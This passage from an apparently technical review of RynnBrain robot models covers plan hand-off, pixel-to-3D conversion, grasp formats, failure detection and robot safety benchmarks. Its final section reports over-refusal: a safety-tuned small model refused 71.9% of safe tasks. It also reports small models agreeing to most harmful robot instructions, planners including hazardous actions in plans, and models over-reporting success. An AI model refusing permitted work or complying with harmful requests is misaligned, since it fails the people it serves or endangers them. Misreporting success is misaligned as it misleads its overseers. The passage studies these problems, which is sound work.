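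| A failed step | Noticing it and stopping safely | Noticing a blocked or short move | Noticing it and asking again |

The verb in RynnBrain-Plan's sentence narrows the controller's choices. To "pick up" something, for example, the gripper must close at the point. RynnBrain-CoP's final answer has no verb, so the controller also needs the original instruction to determine whether a point marks a key to press, a handle to pull or a pillow to lift.

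A robot that knows where to reach can still fail to grasp the object, as happened in DAMO's test of RynnBrain-VLA, its controller for robot arms. Dang and colleagues recorded which object the gripper touched first and whether it picked up the target. RynnBrain-VLA touched the right object first in 29 of 30 trials but picked it up in only 23, so six of its seven failures came after it had reached the target. The version built on Qwen3-VL touched the right object first in all 30 trials and picked it up in 18. Dang and colleagues credit RynnBrain's lead partly to more accurate localization. Since RynnBrain-VLA was no better at choosing the object in these trials, its advantage was in picking it up, perhaps because it aimed at a better spot.

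The same figures are good evidence that a controller can follow coordinates. The prompt template doesn't name the object, and each scene had four or six objects of only two kinds, so a controller that ignored the coordinates would often have reached for the wrong object. The fine-tuned π0.5, which received instructions in the same format, touched the right object first in only 17 trials.

### From a point in the image to a place in the room

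A point in an image fixes a direction from the camera, but not a distance. The pillow could be small and near or large and far away. If a depth sensor supplies the distance Z, the standard pinhole model of a camera gives the other two coordinates:

X = (u − u₀) × Z / f

Y = (v − v₀) × Z / f

Here u and v are the point's pixel coordinates, and u₀ and v₀ are those of the optical centre, where the camera's axis meets the image. The focal length f, also in pixels, describes how strongly the lens magnifies. Z is the point's depth along the camera's axis.

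RynnBrain-CoP's point on the pillow is (347, 369). Suppose the image is 640 by 480 pixels, the focal length is 600 pixels, the optical centre is in the middle of the image and the pillow is 0.8 metres away.

| Step | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Convert to pixels | 0.347 × 640 ≈ 222 | 0.369 × 480 ≈ 177 |
| Subtract the optical centre | 222 − 320 = −98 | 177 − 240 = −63 |
| Multiply by depth, divide by focal length | −98 × 0.8 ÷ 600 ≈ −0.13 m | −63 × 0.8 ÷ 600 ≈ −0.08 m |

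The spot is about 13 cm to the left of the camera's axis and 8 cm above it.

An error of 20 units in the horizontal coordinate is 12.8 pixels, or about 1.7 cm at this distance. That hardly matters for a pillow, but it would make a gripper miss a thin pen. The error in centimetres grows in proportion to depth, so at 2 metres it would be about 4.3 cm.

Near the edge of an object, a small error in the point's position can also cause a large error in depth. If the point lands just outside the pillow, the sensor may measure the wall 40 cm behind it, and the gripper will aim for the wall. RynnBrain-Plan's box can help, because software can compare the depth at the point with depths elsewhere in the box.

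The result is still relative to the camera, while the arm needs a position relative to its own base:

p(robot) = R × p(camera) + t

R describes how the camera is turned relative to the robot, and t gives how far it is from the robot's base. Someone has to measure both. If R is wrong by one degree, the target shifts by about 1.4 cm at 0.8 metres, nearly as much as the 20-unit pointing error. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) describes a system, AMP1, that calibrates a camera on the robot's wrist by taking pictures from several positions and matching details between them.

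If the camera moves, R and t must come from the frame that the model marked. RynnBrain-CoP can choose any frame of a video, so the robot needs a record of where its camera was when that frame was captured. If someone has moved the pillow since then, the calculation will give its old position.

Paths are harder still, because many different movements in the room look like the same line in the image. In the chopsticks example, the middle of the path runs through the air, where a depth sensor measures the distance to whatever is behind the path. A point higher up in the image can mean that the robot should lift the chopsticks or move them further away. The controller has to choose a movement that fits the line and is safe.

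RynnBrain-VLA learns from demonstrations how text coordinates and three camera views relate to arm movements, instead of doing this calculation explicitly. This removes the need to measure R and t, but the controller will probably need new demonstrations if someone moves the cameras.

### Why RynnBrain 1.1 dropped the grasp rectangle

The February base model represented a grasp as the four corners of a tilted rectangle. Li and colleagues replaced this in RynnBrain 1.1 with a contact point and an angle, written as (x, y), θ. The point is the centre of the grasp, and the angle is the direction of the line between the gripper's fingers in the image.

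They object to rectangles mainly because an object usually has many good grasps, while the training data treats one rectangle as correct. The size of a grasp rectangle also depends on the gripper and on how a particular dataset draws it, whereas an object's edges determine the size of the box around it.

The usual score for a predicted rectangle is the area where it overlaps the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. Suppose the correct rectangle on a spatula handle is 2 cm along the handle and 6 cm across it, and the model predicts the same rectangle 1.5 cm further along. The two overlap by 3 square centimetres and cover 21 in total, so the score is only 14%, even though the grip might be just as good.

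Four corners also take eight numbers, which must form a proper rectangle even though the model generates them one after another. The new format needs three numbers. DAMO made 2.6 million training samples for it, many by rendering simulated grasps from camera angles that showed both the contact point and the direction of the fingers.

A complete grasp with a simple gripper takes seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the opening. RynnBrain 1.1 supplies two image coordinates and one rotation, and a depth sensor can supply the third position coordinate. The two remaining rotations set the approach direction. They matter much more for a mug at the back of a shelf than for an object on a table viewed from directly above, where the gripper can usually come straight down.

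Li and colleagues call the point and angle an interface for action, not a complete grasp. They leave depth, approach direction, gripper opening, collisions and the reach of the robot's joints to the controller. They give no accuracy figure because no standard measure accounts for several equally good contact points. Their evidence is a set of pictures in which, for example, the model chooses a mug's handle and adapts when the mug is upside down.

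The 2B and 9B versions can also estimate depth by predicting a 3D box from one image, given the camera's focal length and optical centre. On SUN RGB-D, a test with indoor scenes, the 9B model scores 41.1, compared with 48.3 for Google's Gemini Robotics-ER. But this test counts a box as correct even if it overlaps the true one by only 15%. For a mug 8 cm wide, a box of the right size could be almost 6 cm off to one side and still count, so the score doesn't show whether the boxes are accurate enough for grasping.

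### Other ways to pass on a plan

**Plain words** are the easiest hand-off to adopt, because most VLAs already accept them and people can read them. In simulated and real tests with two-armed robots, *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) found that a carefully designed system in which a VLM directs a VLA did better than both a VLA alone and a simple version of the same system, so adding a planner is not enough by itself. One design choice was how to decide that a step had ended, which RynnBrain-Plan leaves to something outside the model.

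*SparkVLA* (2026) also builds stopping into its design. Its planner and controller both started from π0.5, and together they beat π0.5 alone by 34.83% on a benchmark of long tasks.

Written instructions are least reliable when several objects look alike. In DAMO's trials of text plans from Gemini, Dang and colleagues saw frequent errors in grasping and placing identical objects, but they did not report how many.

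**Paths and waypoints** can show how to move as well as where to go. However, *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) found that the controller in one system made little use of the waypoints it received from a planner. The planner also needed 57 runs of a large model to write one plan, because it wrote the waypoints token by token. Writing them in blocks cut this to at most eight runs, and changes to the controller's design and training made the waypoints influence its movements more.

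RynnBrain-CoP could have the same delay, since it writes its paths token by token and a ten-point path contains 20 numbers plus punctuation. The grasping test results suggest that RynnBrain-VLA uses a single target when given one, but DAMO has never given it a path to follow.

A controller has less to learn when the model marks a pixel to head for and software calculates that point's position in 3D. Embodied-Navigator, a navigation model that UnderTides published on Hugging Face, chooses one of four camera views and marks a pixel in it. Software uses depth to convert the pixel to a 3D target, as in the pillow calculation, and a separate controller drives the robot there. The target gives the controller an explicit distance, and one answer can cover a longer stretch than RynnBrain-Nav's fixed step.

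Embodied-Navigator succeeds on 66.2% of R2R-CE routes and 65.7% of RxR-CE routes, which is 7.6 and 9.6 points more than RynnBrain-Nav. Its four cameras may explain much of the lead. It succeeded in 60 of 100 real-world trials. But it needs a depth sensor and software that tracks the robot's position, and it can falsely detect arrival when the goal is out of view.

**Internal signals** can carry details that are hard to express in words or points. For example, the July RynnBrain-VLA sends 64 numbers to SONIC, the Unitree G1's whole-body controller, so RynnBrain-VLA doesn't have to coordinate each joint of the legs and torso itself. But a person can't read these numbers, and another controller can't use them. The rival model in the chair-pulling test, GR00T N1.7, also used SONIC, so the test doesn't show that this hand-off works better than others.

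A single model avoids the hand-off and can react to every new image. Li and colleagues' robot tests, with success rates around 90%, are good evidence for this approach on tasks with three to five sub-tasks. Memory is a weakness on other tasks. *Mind2Act World* (2026) sorted the failures of two such models and recorded 924 memory failures for G0.5 and 1,011 for InternW0.

It also examined GPT-6 Astra working as an agent. Physical execution was the largest category of failure for all three systems, at 41.4% for G0.5, 37.2% for InternW0 and 55.3% for GPT-6 Astra, so even a very capable planner still depends on how well the robot grips objects.

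A general-purpose model acting as an agent can nevertheless do very well. On RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks, AMP1 succeeded in 85.6% of trials with Gemini 4 Argon and 82.8% with Claude Opus 5.5. Faults in the benchmark caused about two-thirds of the failures. With Gemini, AMP1 or its connection to the model caused only 52 failures in 1,200 trials. These results weaken the case for a specialized planner like RynnBrain-Plan, although a small open model can still be useful where a robot has to run without an outside service.

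### Noticing that a step has failed

Dang and colleagues do not describe any component that checks whether RynnBrain-Plan's previous step worked. The July control software can switch between sources of action, which may let an operator take over, but Li and colleagues do not describe an automatic check either. They list revising plans from feedback as future work.

*Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in eight models, including the 9B version of RynnBrain 1.1. Its benchmark has 870 household tasks in two simulators. The model chooses actions based on pictures, and software carries them out by changing the scene directly, so grip and balance don't matter. In some tasks, the software is set to make an action fail, and the model has to detect the failure and recover.

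The best model completed 50.5% of the tasks in one simulator and 35.1% in the other, so RynnBrain scored no higher than that. Models fine-tuned for robots did worse than general-purpose ones. The general-purpose models included Qwen3.5-9B, which DAMO turned into this version of RynnBrain. Training a model to point and answer spatial questions therefore doesn't seem to make it better at planning when a task involves surprises.

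The result may not fully apply to RynnBrain-Plan, which was fine-tuned on long dialogues and writes sentences with coordinates. The test used a base model and required it to call tools.

Wei, Fang and colleagues also built software that makes a model check its own work. After each movement, the model compares pictures from before and after and records success, failure or an unclear result. Only confirmed results count as progress. These checks and a written memory of the scene together raised the success rates of two Qwen models by 11.1 to 28.6 percentage points without further training. Similar software could be an easy addition to RynnBrain-Plan, whose history doesn't record whether each step worked.

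Models still often misjudge whether a robot has succeeded. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) asked 13 models to judge from recordings whether each of 2,197 robot attempts had succeeded. The best model scored 0.77 on balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 0.5. The study didn't include RynnBrain, but Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a close relative of the model behind RynnBrain-8B, scored 0.69.

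The models did well when success meant that an object had visibly moved. On assembly tasks that depended on contact, none scored above 0.60, and in doubtful cases they tended to report success. Cropping the picture to the relevant region raised the best score by about two points, and RynnBrain's boxes could supply that region. For grasps, the controller often has better evidence than a camera, because fingers that close completely are holding nothing.

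The system then has to decide what to do. *Bridging Task Planning and Execution for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) compares a checker that reports only success or failure with one that interprets the failure and picks the least disruptive remedy. The second mainly saves time, which matters because planning took about 6 to 32 seconds, far too long to repeat after every missed grasp. When the failure made the whole plan useless, both had to start again.

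*Harness VLA* (2026) also checks progress after each command, but it uses the benchmark's success test, which a robot in a kitchen wouldn't have.

### Dangerous instructions

RynnBrain's output formats leave little room for refusal. RynnBrain-Plan must answer with one sentence containing coordinates, and RynnBrain-Nav can refuse only by choosing `STOP`, which also means it has arrived. The models may still refuse some requests, because they are based on general-purpose conversational models. But DAMO reports no tests of this, and RynnBrain isn't among the models in the safety tests below.

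*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on 1,632 tasks in which the right response might be to go ahead, refuse, ask a question, add precautions, recover from a failure or call a person. A model scored only if it chose the right response, understood the risk and proposed a workable action. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 56.1% on single pictures and 61.5% on sequences.

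Small models were much worse at refusing harmful requests. In the sequences, Qwen3.5-2B agreed to 78.5% of them, and RoboBrain 2.0-7B, a model made for robots, agreed to 83.5%. DAMO built RynnBrain 1.1-2B from Qwen3.5-2B, and RynnBrain's list of training data has no safety category, so there is little reason to expect it to do much better.

After Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on their safety examples, it accepted none of the harmful requests in the sequences, but it also failed to go ahead in 71.9% of the cases where doing so was safe, up from 10.5% before fine-tuning.

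An ordinary request can be dangerous too, for example if the plate that the robot is about to microwave has a metal spoon on it. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on such hazards, using written descriptions instead of pictures. The best models identified more than 90% of unsafe single actions. When the models had to plan a whole task, Gemini 3 Pro finished safely 78.19% of the time and no other model reached 65%. A planner can therefore identify an action as dangerous and still include it in a long plan.

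Limits on movement don't solve this problem. *Inspect Robots* (2026), which measures how often language models refuse unsafe instructions for robot arms, also uses software that keeps every command within the arm's operating limits. This software can prevent impossible or excessive movements, but it wouldn't stop an arm from putting a spoon in a microwave, because those movements are well within its limits.

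A separate model could check each step before the robot moves. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes one that takes an image and a proposed action, assesses whether the action is risky, and identifies the hazard. Such a guard would work well with RynnBrain-Plan, which writes each step as a readable sentence describing a whole action, but it couldn't interpret the 64 numbers that RynnBrain-VLA sends to SONIC.
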